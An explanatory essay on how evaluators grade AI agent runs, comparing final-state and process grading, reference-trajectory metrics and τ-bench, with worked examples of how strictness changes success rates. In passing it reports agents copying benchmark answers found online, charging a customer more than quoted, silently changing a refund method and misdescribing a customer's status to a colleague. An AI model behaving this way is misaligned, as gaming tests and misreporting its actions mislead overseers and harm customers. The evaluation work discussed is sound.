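# How to grade AI agent runs: corrected errors, final results and the effect of leniency on success rates

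## What an evaluator has to decide about a run

An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts toward a goal with little human help. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which agents work. At each step the model writes some text, often including reasoning, and the text usually triggers a tool call. The result of the call, or its error message, goes back to the model as input for the next step. The loop stops when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. A loop can last from a handful of calls to thousands.

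Developers and outside testers measure agents by setting them tasks and counting successes. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the point where it stops. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, results and, where the software logs it, reasoning. The *final state* is the condition of the database, files or web page when the run ends. A *grader* is the program, language model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the terms trial, transcript and outcome for the run, trajectory and final state, and makes the same distinction between record and result. An agent may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome, in the guide's sense, is whether the reservation exists in the database.

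Grading an agent's run takes more judgment than grading an exam question with one right answer. Over two hundred steps, an agent may mistype a command and fix it, charge the wrong card and refund it, delete a file nobody mentioned, or finish four of the five changes the user asked for. Whether such a run counts as a success depends on rules the evaluator chose, sometimes without noticing, and those rules affect the published success rate.

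### Programs, language models and people as graders

A program can grade a run by comparing a database with the expected one, running a test suite over changed code, or searching an answer for a string. This is fast, cheap and reproducible, but according to Anthropic's guide, it can reject valid answers that do not match the expected pattern. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, in part because the grader expected "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". It scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and the scaffold was made less restrictive. A *false fail* is a run that should have passed but that the grader failed; a *false pass* is the opposite.

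An LLM judge is a language model that grades all or part of a run against written criteria. It can grade open-ended work, such as a support conversation, that a program can't grade by comparing strings. It also costs more than a program, can return different verdicts on the same run, and needs checking against human graders. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the judge in *CXBench*, a benchmark of customer service in regulated industries, with a human expert on 120 runs. The two agreed on whether the agent had followed the required process in 88% of the runs. The paper's figures imply that the expert failed 93 of the 120, so a judge that failed every run would still have agreed with the expert on 78%. The expert failed about three in ten of the runs that the judge passed. The team had also used these runs to refine the judge, so agreement on new runs could be lower.

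Evaluators calibrate LLM judges against the verdicts of human experts, but experts are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using programs where possible, LLM judges where the task needs them, and people sparingly, as a check. People also disagree, so the guide's test of a good task is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict.

### The choices

A *self-corrected error* is a mistake that an agent makes and later repairs in the same run, without outside help. An evaluator can ignore the error, penalise it or reward the repair, but each option requires a definition of error that excludes normal exploration, such as a search that finds nothing. *ReTerm* (2026), a study of recovery training for agents that work in a command-line terminal, does not count routine exploration or inconsequential typos as errors. It counts an error as recovered only if the trajectory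 shows the mistake, the corrective action and later evidence that the correction worked; the agent's own claim of success is not enough. A run can contain a recovered error and still fail for some other reason.

An agent can correct a mistake too late for the correction to count. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with non-fungible tokens, which are blockchain records of ownership. Under its rules, if the blockchain reverts an agent's transaction, the agent can try again and still pass. An agent that grants a forbidden approval, which lets another party move the token, fails even if it revokes the approval a moment later. The reverted transaction changed nothing, but the approval left the token exposed until the agent revoked it.

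That second case also involves a broken rule, and evaluators differ on how much to penalize broken rules. Tasks often include instructions about how to do the work as well as what to achieve. In CXBench, for example, some bank customers dispute a transaction. Two agents can file the identical dispute while only one gives the customer a notice that US regulation requires, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by looking at the filed dispute. Yu and colleagues fail the agent that omitted the notice.

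An evaluator who fails runs for rule-breaking also has to decide which rules are serious enough. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent had violated some procedure in 48 of them. Across the wider set of Claude runs, though, 449 of 723 violations consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbade but few customers would mind. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic without the calculator tool it should have used. Those are a bit more worrying, because a miscalculation could lead to a wrong refund.

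A *side effect* is a change that the agent made and the task did not ask for. A grader that checks only whether the requested booking exists cannot detect that the agent also deleted another booking, but a grader that compares the whole database before and after the run can. Wang and colleagues planted 285 unwanted asset transfers in otherwise correct trajectories. A check of the task's goal and stated conditions caught 6 of them, while a comparison of the starting and final states caught all 285. Broad comparisons can also miss side effects. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, grades with unit tests over database changes, and *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audited 48 of its tasks for unwanted changes that the tests let through.

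An evaluator also has to decide how to grade unfinished work. Anthropic recommends partial credit, arguing that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. This makes sense for a developer who wants to see progress. But a success rate requires each run to either pass or fail, so an evaluator who gives partial credit must also choose how much credit counts as a pass.

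The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so an evaluator who gives it several runs must decide how to count them. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds 75% of the time. Over three independent runs, its pass^3 is 0.75³, about 42%, while its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The guide recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for agents that deal with customers.

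It is possible to settle nearly all of this in a single formula. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a suite of 300 tasks, score each run as

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness), with α + β = 1.

Completion is a weighted sum of rubric items, so unfinished work can earn partial credit. Safety is a multiplier, so one match with a forbidden action reduces the whole score to zero. Robustness measures recovery from tool failures, which the testers can cause on purpose. It is the share of failed tool types from which the agent later got a successful response. A run passes if its score exceeds 0.75. Each task gets three runs, from which the suite reports both pass@3 and pass^3. A run with no injected faults gets full marks for robustness. Ye and colleagues injected none in their main comparison, so every agent there got full marks without having recovered from anything.

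Evaluators can also make a choice by accident, when the grader never runs. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found this in a public ranking, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in its results for the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends, and a general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that ending. The grader ran on 51% of this agent's runs, compared with 98% for a rival agent built for the benchmark. The leaderboard stored the general-purpose agent's ungraded runs as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's accuracy on tasks that involve the database rose from 0.30 to 0.43, and its 13-point deficit became a tie. Updating a grader can also change a ranking. When τ²-bench corrected its grading of banking tasks, re-grading the saved runs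 moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

### The case for grading the final state

*Final-state grading* judges a run's success only by its final state or final answer. *Process grading* judges it wholly or partly by the steps in the trajectory. Final-state grading is more common, for decent reasons.

The best of them is that most tasks have many valid solutions. A programmer can fix a bug in several places, and a travel agent can look up the customer first or the flight first. Anthropic reports that people who write tests are often inclined to require particular tool calls in a particular order. It found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, and it advises evaluators to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". A check on the final state can also be too narrow. In an example from Anthropic's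 guide, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task by finding the customer something better. But a check on the steps can reject valid solutions in many more ways.

Outcome-only grading also takes less work. A program can compare two database states in moments and get the same result every time, whereas a person or a model has to read a trajectory. Kirgis and colleagues, who criticize outcome-only grading, grant that it is "simple, scalable, and appears objective".

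Users mostly want the result. Someone who asks for a bug fix does not care that the agent opened the wrong file first. Kirgis and colleagues call this the "a win is a win" objection to their own position. According to this objection, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has shown a capability, evaluators should not dictate its methods, and anyone worried about harmful actions can test for those separately.

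### What a final-state check cannot detect

A correct final state is weak evidence about how the agent got there. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes τ-bench tasks in which a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing and returns immediately also leaves it unchanged. That agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail ones. Its scores are the same under pass@k and pass^k for every k, so repeating the runs does not reveal the problem.

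Agents also cheat, or do something close to it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the ranking that Liu audited, describes agents that looked up the benchmark online and copied the answer, and others that booked flights with the wrong credit card, a mistake that would matter a lot to a customer. A pass/fail score also doesn't show how serious a failure was. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails through a syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code repository, both of which would score zero.

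Critics of the view that "a win is a win" argue that it confuses evaluation with deployment. A deployed agent only has to get the job done, but a benchmark is meant to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on luck or a leaked answer predicts very little. This seems right for benchmarks that inform decisions about release or purchase. The argument is weaker when the evaluator only wants to know whether something is possible at all, because a lucky success may be enough to show that.

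The share of problems that an evaluation misses varies a lot. Ye and colleagues compared a plain LLM judge with their own combination of logs, fixed checks and model judgments. The plain judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the failures to recover from faults that the combination detected. Wang and colleagues graded 3,195 runs by 15 models on both the final state and the full trajectory. They found that 63 runs, about 2%, passed on the final state but failed on the full trajectory. In 43 of those, the agent had granted a forbidden approval.

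Process grading has drawbacks too. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines it as assigning structured scores or labels to the log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning, and contrasts it with "black-box evaluations". (It describes a feature of a hosted service; OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the Evals platform, including its graders, to shut down on November 30, 2026.) When runs are long, language models do most of the reading, and it is fair to question whether their grades are reliable. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader. That is plausible, though the three-in-ten disagreement in CXBench suggests the reading is not easy either. Government testers are working on it nonetheless. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent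 Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes joint work with the UK AI Security Institute on tools that scan trajectories for cheating and other measurement problems.

The two camps are closer than they seem. Anthropic objects to checking for a fixed sequence of steps, but in the same guide it advises evaluators to read transcripts regularly. Its sample grading for a refund task checks both that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the refund went through.

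### One set of runs, three success rates

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 runs. In 40 it does everything right. In 20 it makes an error, repairs it and reaches the right result without disturbing anything else. In 10 it produces the requested result but causes damage elsewhere, for example by overwriting another customer's record. In the other 30 it fails to produce the result.

| Rule | Runs accepted | Success rate |
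|---|---|---|
| The requested result is there | 40 + 20 + 10 | 70% |
| The result is there and nothing else is damaged | 40 + 20 | 60% |
| As above, and the agent made no error on the way | 40 | 40% |

Nothing about the agent changes between the rows. Of two rules applied to the same runs, the *lenient* one accepts runs that the *strict* one rejects. Let N be the number of runs, L the number that the lenient rule accepts, and R the number of those L that the strict rule rejects. The lenient success rate is L/N. The strict rate is (L − R)/N, which equals (L/N) × (1 − R/L). Write f for R/L, the share of leniently graded successes that the strict rule rejects, and this becomes

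strict rate = lenient rate × (1 − f).

From the top row of the table to the bottom, f is 30/70, or about 0.43, and 70% × (1 − 0.43) gives 40%. From the middle row to the bottom, f is 20/60, or about 0.33, and 60% × (1 − 0.33) also gives 40%.

The identity holds only if the strict rule accepts nothing that the lenient rule rejects. Real graders don't always meet this condition. When Liu re-graded 800 older τ²-bench airline runs under the benchmark's revised criteria, 77 verdicts changed, some from fail to pass and some from pass to fail. Neither version was consistently stricter, so no single f relates the two scores.

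If every agent had the same f, a stricter rule would shrink all the scores in proportion, so the ranking changes only when f differs between agents. The invented agent, A, succeeds in 70% of runs under the most lenient rule and 40% under the strictest. A second invented agent, B, succeeds in 60% under the most lenient rule, and the strictest rule rejects only a tenth of those successes. B's strict rate is therefore 60% × 0.9 = 54%, which moves it from ten points behind A to fourteen points ahead. In general, the lower-ranked agent overtakes when its lenient rate times its (1 − f) exceeds the same product for the other agent, so B overtakes A once A's f passes about 0.23. If an evaluator knows that f is at most 0.1 for every agent, then an agent with a lenient rate of 70% cannot fall behind any agent whose lenient rate is below 63%.

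Yu and colleagues graded 840 runs by seven models, first on the outcome alone and then on outcome and process together. The success rate fell from 69.3% to 13.8%, so f was about 0.80.

| Model | Outcome only | f | Outcome and process |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-flash | 77.5% | 0.83 | 13.3% |
| gpt-5.4 | 64.2% | 0.68 | 20.8% |

DeepSeek's model leads by about 13 points under the lenient rule and trails by 7.5 points under the strict one. The strict rates come from 16 and 25 successes out of 120 runs each, and their confidence intervals overlap, so this swap could be noise. The fall from 69.3% to 13.8% is far too large to be noise. On NFTBench, final-state grading passed only 63 extra runs out of 3,195. Changing the rule there moved no model's headline score by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and two pairs of neighbouring models swapped ranks.

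## Requiring the agent to follow a reference sequence of steps

In the most rigid kind of process grading, someone lists in advance the tool calls that a good run should contain, and a program compares the agent's calls with this list, known as the *reference trajectory*. The program doesn't check whether the agent completed the task, which causes most of the problems with this method.

### The metrics

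In January 2025 Google added six trajectory metrics to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI developers. Sigler and Nardini (2025), in *Introducing agent evaluation in Vertex AI Gen AI evaluation service*, argued that developers need to understand the path an agent takes as well as its output. The current documentation, Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, defines five of the six as comparisons with a reference:

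- Exact match is 1 if the agent made the same calls as the reference, in the same order, with nothing added. Otherwise it is 0.
- In-order match is 1 if the agent made all the reference calls in the reference order. Extra calls are allowed.
- Any-order match is 1 if the agent made all the reference calls in any order. Extra calls are allowed here too.
- Precision = (agent's calls that also appear in the reference) / (all the agent's calls).
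- Recall = (reference calls that also appear in the agent's trajectory) / (all reference calls).

The remaining metric records only whether the agent used one named tool.

LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, offers four matching modes in its AgentEvals package. According to LangChain's *Agent Evals*, *strict* mode requires the same messages and tool calls in the same order, though the wording of the messages can differ. *Unordered* mode requires the same calls in any order, with no extra calls. *Superset* mode is closer to Google's any-order match because it allows extra calls. *Subset* mode accepts only calls that appear in the reference but doesn't require all of them, so an agent that stops after the first of three required calls still passes.

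Evaluators also have to decide what makes two tool calls the same. By default, LangChain requires the same tool with the same arguments. In Google Cloud's sample data, the reference turns off device 2 but the agent turns off device 3, which would be a perfect match if evaluators compared only tool names.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a report into an archive folder. The reference sequence is to find the report (A), copy it to the archive (B) and delete the original (C). The agent finds the report (A), copies it to the wrong folder (X), deletes that copy (undoing X), and then does B and C. The files end up where they should be.

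Exact match gives 0, because the agent made five calls and the reference has three. In-order match gives 1, because A, B and C occur in that order, so any-order match also gives 1. Recall is 3/3. Precision is 3/5, because X and its reversal are not in the reference.

The table also includes two other runs. In one, the agent makes the same mistake and doesn't remove the stray copy. In the other, it finds the report and then uses a single "move" command, D, instead of B and C.

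| Rule | Repaired: A, X, undo X, B, C | Not repaired: A, X, B, C | Other route: A, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, strict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unordered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In-order match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any-order match, superset | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 3/5 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recall | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| Correct final state? | Yes | No | Yes |

The agent that moved the file did nothing wrong and arguably did the job best, but it fails every pass/fail rule in the table. Precision also ranks the other two runs in the wrong order. The agent that cleaned up scores 0.60 and the one that left a mess scores 0.75, because cleaning up takes an extra call. If the cleanup took ten calls, precision would fall to 3/14.

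Google Cloud's precision formula also doesn't penalize repeated calls or calls made in the wrong order. An agent that makes call A five times before B and C gets 7/7, because every call appears in the reference. Pydantic, which publishes another evaluation library, accounts for order by computing precision and recall from the longest sequence of calls that the run and the reference share in the same order. An agent that calls C, B, A then scores 1/3 instead of 3/3. The repaired run still gets a precision of 3/5 with this method.

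### The Berkeley leaderboard's combined rule

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses reference trajectories more loosely. It tests tool use, from single calls to multi-step work. Its multi-turn part has 800 conversations in simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. A scripted user makes requests over several turns, and each turn has its own list of reference calls.

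Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, worked out the grading rule from the leaderboard's code. The checker executes the agent's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. A turn passes if it meets two conditions:

1. Both copies are in the same visible state at the end of the turn.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned also appears among the results the agent has obtained so far, in any order.

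A turn also fails if the agent makes no call where the reference has one, and the whole conversation fails if any turn fails. The code contains a check on the order of calls, but the developers have switched it off.

Redundant lookups therefore do not affect the grade. A redundant change is harmless only if it leaves the visible state as the reference does, or if the agent reverses it before the turn ends. If the archive request were a single turn, the repaired run would pass and the run with the stray copy would fail. The agent that moved the file would satisfy the first condition but probably fail the second, because it never receives whatever confirmations the copy and delete commands return. Liu and Han (2026) likewise found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that an agent can fail an item by reaching the same goal through a different sequence of calls.

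Under this kind of grading, an agent that makes a mistake in turn two fails even if it notices and fully corrects the mistake in turn three. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) list runs that ended before a later corrective action among the causes of wrong verdicts on BFCL. Their three experts reviewed 200 tasks attempted by MiniMax-M2.7 and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. In a sample of 50 multi-turn tasks, 20 of the 25 official failures were state mismatches. Some of those were real failures, while others were due to punctuation or details irrelevant to the request. The team is also proposing a replacement benchmark, so it has some stake in the result. *Forethought* (2026) describes what looks like the same review, with three annotators and about 89 hours of work, and does not claim that the annotators were independent of the system it was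 testing.

The requirement to make a call also penalizes agents that ask questions. The scripted user can't answer, so an agent that stops to check before deleting something has made no call and fails the turn. Two of the four multi-turn categories include a turn where the agent lacks a value or a tool and is supposed to ask for it, but the checker skips that turn. Liu and Han compared 223 such turns with versions that had nothing missing, and recorded whether each model went ahead with a state-changing call. Of seven models, gpt-5.4 was the best at acting when it had what it needed and holding back when it didn't. It ranked sixth on the same items under the official rule. Adding one line that told gpt-5.4 not to ask questions raised its official score by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but didn't detectably improve its decisions about when to act.

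### Scoring the same runs under two rules

No published study seems to grade the same runs both by a full match to the reference sequence and by the final state alone, though a few come close.

Kovalenko and Redchych re-scored logged BFCL runs under a stricter rule. A conversation succeeds only if it passes the official check, makes no destructive calls beyond those in the reference and duplicates no changes. They count a call as destructive if it erases or replaces data, affects someone other than the user, transfers money or has a physical effect, such as braking a car. The table gives results for the leaderboard's basic category, with 200 conversations per model. As before, f is the share of successes under lenient grading that the strict rule rejects.

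| Model | Official rule | f | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 77.0% | 0.19 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.5% | 0.03 | 69.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.0% | 0.06 | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 0.11 | 46.5% |

Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model trained for tool calling, loses first place to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude now leads by only 13 conversations out of 200, but the two models swap places in all four categories. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the categories are variations on the same 200 scenarios. The ranking of the 11 open models hardly changes, and the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.98.

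It's less clear how bad the rejected runs were. All of them had passed the state check, so in the basic category the extra calls left no visible difference from the reference at the end of the turn. Some of these calls may have been reckless deletions that the agent later reversed, and others may have been repairs. The repaired archive run would fail this rule, because deleting the stray copy is one more deletion than the reference contains. The run that used "move" would fail too, since Kovalenko and Redchych classify moving a file as destructive. That may be acceptable for a benchmark of caution, but not all of the 14.5 points that Llama-xLAM-2-8B lost came from runs that did damage.

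*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports both exact match and final-answer accuracy, as graded by an LLM judge, for ten models, most of them now superseded. On indirectly worded requests, GPT5-mini used exactly the reference tools 15.5% of the time and answered correctly 38.0% of the time, so exact match rejects at least 59% of the runs in which it answered correctly. For Claude-4, the rates were 44.5% and 51.7%, which makes the minimum 14%. The team had removed tools with overlapping functions, so agents had fewer alternative routes than they would in most real systems. But some of the correct answers may have come mostly from what the model already knew.

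Exact match was not always stricter than accuracy, either. On tasks where each tool call depends on the one before, six of the ten models scored higher on exact match. An agent can match the reference perfectly while passing the wrong inputs, because He and colleagues compare only the names of the tools.

Partial credit for following the reference steps can produce much higher scores than checking the result. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping and spatial analysis tasks, agents performed 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. The two measures were almost perfectly correlated across models (r = 0.99), so either could be used to rank these agents, but only the share of tasks solved gives an idea of how often their work is usable.

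### When a fixed path makes sense

The best argument for requiring specific steps is that some steps are part of the job. In CXBench, for example, bank agents must give a certain notice. Other examples are checking identity before a refund and, from LangChain, looking up a policy before authorizing an action.

An any-order match accepts an agent that pays the refund and verifies the customer afterwards. Anthropic's sample grader for refunds would accept this too, since it requires both calls but doesn't specify their order. An in-order match is better, particularly if the reference contains only the mandatory steps. If the reference is just "verify, refund", an agent can make any number of lookups and still pass.

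Even then, an agent could pass after refunding an unverified customer if it reversed the payment, verified the customer and refunded again, because the required sequence would still be in the run. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents written in Java, fails any run that uses a forbidden tool or repeats a tool the developer has marked as single-use, before it compares sequences. Marking the refund tool as single-use would catch the early refund, but it would also fail an agent that verified the customer first and then used the tool again to correct a wrong amount.

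Path rules also suit regression testing, where a developer changes a prompt or swaps a model and wants to know whether the agent's behaviour has changed. *Evaluation Criteria*, part of the documentation for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), lists this use first, followed by checking fixed workflows and tasks where small deviations have large consequences. ADK's default is exact match, which seems reasonable for regression testing because a developer can review a false fail in a few minutes, but it would be a poor default for a published success rate.

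A reference sequence can also help to locate faults, because graders cannot tell from a wrong final answer whether the agent chose the wrong tool, passed the wrong value or left out a step. By comparing trajectories, He and colleagues found that performance fell most steeply as tasks grew from three tools to five, and that models often confused tools with similar functions.

Requiring a fixed sequence of steps penalizes valid alternatives, which is why Anthropic advises grading results. Several teams have tried to make the reference more flexible. *AuditKIT* (2026), an evaluation library, lets the evaluator list several valid routes and scores the run against one of them. *AgentLens* (2026) merges two or more passing runs of the same coding task into a branching reference and treats equivalent commands as the same step. *M^3-Bench* (2025) matches calls by tool and content regardless of when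 they occur, so a call can still match if the agent gets it wrong at first and corrects it later.

These methods reduce false fails, but an agent that finds a route nobody has recorded will still lose marks for it. That will probably happen more often as agents improve. To credit unforeseen solutions, an evaluator has to check what the agent achieved, and can keep path rules for the few steps that are compulsory.

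## Customer-service tasks graded by the final database

τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, checks what the agent achieved and pays little attention to how. Each task does come with a reference sequence of tool calls, but the grader uses it mainly to work out what the database should contain at the end. An agent that gets there by another route can pass.

### How the grader works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions about what the customer wants and knows. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a target state.

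*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes one of the airline tasks. A customer has a business-class booking from Atlanta to Philadelphia on May 23 and wants to travel a day later on the cheapest economy fare. He lives in Princeton, so he could also fly into Newark. In the target database, the booking is in economy on two particular flights on May 24, and the refund has gone to his gift card. The instructions must be this specific because the grader accepts only one final database. If the customer had been happy with any cheap flight, several databases would have been right.

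Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept the shop and the airline and added a telecom company, where the customer has tools too and may have to restart a phone or turn off airplane mode. They also extended the grading to five possible checks. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents that reuses the τ²-bench grader unchanged, describes them:

- Database: the program replays the reference calls on a fresh copy of the database, and the agent's database must match the result.
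- Communication: the agent's replies contain every required piece of information, such as a confirmation number.
- Actions: the agent made the required changes with the correct arguments.
- Status: the customer's device ends up in the right condition, for example with mobile data switched on.
- Assertions: certain written statements about the conversation are true, for example that the agent confirmed the refund.

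Each task uses some of these checks. Every check scores 0 or 1, and the run's score is the product of those scores, so one failed check fails the run. The telecom tasks use only the status check.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a study of how to build harder tasks of this kind, gives the usual reason for grading the final state, which is that many trajectories can lead to the target. It notes that this method overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction, but uses it for simplicity and to keep its scores comparable with those of other studies. Yao and colleagues themselves warned that a full score may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run.

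Under these rules, many errors that an agent corrects itself don't affect its grade. In one run of the Atlanta task, the model Kimi-K2-Thinking mistyped the customer's ID, got an error message and tried again. The error didn't change the database, so it didn't affect the grade. Mistakes that change the database are harder to undo. A cancelled booking stays in the airline's records, with its cancellation and refund listed, so an agent that books the wrong flight, cancels it and books the right one will probably fail. A telecom agent that makes and corrects a similar mistake can pass, because the grader only checks whether the phone works at the end. For the same reason, the grader could miss a change to the account that nobody asked for.

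*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that each additional mistake that changes the database cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and up to 96% on the retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower an agent's chance of passing from 75% to about 19%. Some of this effect is built into the benchmark, because the program grades runs by comparing databases.

The simulated customer can also make a run fail. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 13 of them, the customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from completing the task. If such mistakes occurred independently in 13% of runs, a flawless agent would pass all four runs on only 57% of tasks (0.87⁴).

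Sierra, the company behind the series, released the current version, τ³-bench, on March 18, 2026. It adds voice conversations and a banking domain, where agents must find the relevant policy among 698 documents. Success on the banking tasks still depends on whether the agent made the right database updates. The studies below used earlier versions.

### Adding six conditions to the database check

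Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, tested how many successes would still count as successes after a closer look at the conversation. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all since superseded, on the retail and airline tasks, with four runs per task. They call the benchmark τ-bench, but their task descriptions use the fields of the τ²-bench grader, so they probably ran the newer versions of the tasks.

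A success stood only if the run also met six conditions:

1. The agent's actions followed the policy.
2. Its statements about the policy were accurate.
3. It did what it told the customer it had done, and reported what it did.
4. The prices, dates and other data it gave matched what its tools had returned.
5. It respected the customer's stated preferences.
6. It answered every direct question or explained why it could not.

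GPT-5 judged whether each of the six conditions was met. Most of them concern what the agent told the customer, which the database doesn't record. Cao and colleagues also checked tone, customer identity and the handling of personal data, but left these checks out of the gate because all three models had perfect scores on them.

In the table, "gated" means that all six conditions held, and f is again the share of successes that the stricter rule rejects.

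| Tasks and model | Success rate | f | Gated success rate | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 0.27 | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 0.56 | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 0.76 | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 0.27 | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 0.38 | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 0.78 | 9% | 18% | 2% |

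On the retail tasks, Mistral led Kimi by seven points before gating and trailed by eleven after it. Given Kimi's gated rate of 27%, Mistral would have kept its lead with any f below 0.60. Mistral's original lead may have been partly luck, since seven points is a modest gap on about 115 tasks with four runs each. Kimi's gated lead is harder to attribute to luck. On the airline tasks, Kimi was ahead under both rules.

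The fall in pass^4 is steeper because a single violation in four runs fails the task. If each of GPT-5's retail successes had independently had a 27% chance of a violation, its pass^4 would have fallen from 58% to about 16%. It fell only to 24%, which suggests that violations cluster on certain tasks, or that the tasks GPT-5 always solves are also easier to solve without a violation. GPT-5 could do most of the retail work properly. It solved 92% of the tasks at least once in four runs, and 87% at least once without a violation. For Mistral, those figures were 84% and 36%.

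The Atlanta run shows the kind of error the gate catches. Kimi offered a travel certificate as one option for the refund, and the customer chose it. The system rejected the certificate, and Kimi switched to the gift card without telling him. The target specified the gift card, so the final database was correct. Kimi had also told the customer that his second flight left at 5 p.m., but the database listed 11 p.m. In another run that ended with the correct database, Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's consent and charged $209.

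Each of the gate's four conditions on policy, execution and data must hold throughout the run, so an agent that misstates a baggage rule fails even if it corrects itself two messages later. A failed or redundant look-up is allowed, because efficiency isn't one of the six conditions. In the Atlanta run, offering the certificate was already a violation, so the run would still have failed if the agent had then asked about using the gift card instead. That is harsh, because the question would have solved the customer's problem.

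### Passing by changing nothing

Mistral scored 40% on the airline tasks, only two percentage points more than the 38% an agent scores by doing nothing, although the two figures may come from different versions of the tasks.

Capable models also benefit from tasks whose target is an unchanged database. Cao and colleagues describe eight runs in detail, and five of them passed because the database had not changed. These runs illustrate how this happens, but they were chosen for their severity, so five in eight is not an estimate of how often it happens.

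In one run, a customer wanted business class for three passengers if it cost less than $1,000 extra. Mistral quoted a new total of $1,197, which was the price per passenger, and the customer told it to go ahead. The conversation ended before Mistral called any tool. The expected final database had no changes, so the run passed, but a real customer would have arrived at the airport with economy tickets for the wrong day. In another run, Mistral agreed to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel and also promised a $100 certificate. That run passed because Mistral never canceled the ticket or issued the certificate.

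GPT-5 passed a task in which a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. It looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. The colleague might well have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The benchmark's database doesn't record anything after the handover, so the grader found no error.

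To fix this, the grader would have to check for something the agent must do, such as telling the customer why the ticket could not be refunded. Adding more prohibitions would not help, because an agent that never replies violates none of them. It already meets both written assertions for the cancellation task, which are that the agent should not cancel the booking and should not change the flight.

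### How reliable the judge was

Cao and colleagues checked GPT-5's judgments in three ways. First, they counted an extra tool call as a confirmed error if it was not in the task's reference list. This confirmed 60 of 67 calls judged unnecessary and 155 of 171 judged harmful or forbidden, but it is fairly weak evidence, since a reasonable call can be missing from the list. They also read a random sample of 150 other findings and agreed with 134. Finally, they read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but failed the gate, and confirmed a violation in 30 of 32 runs for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral.

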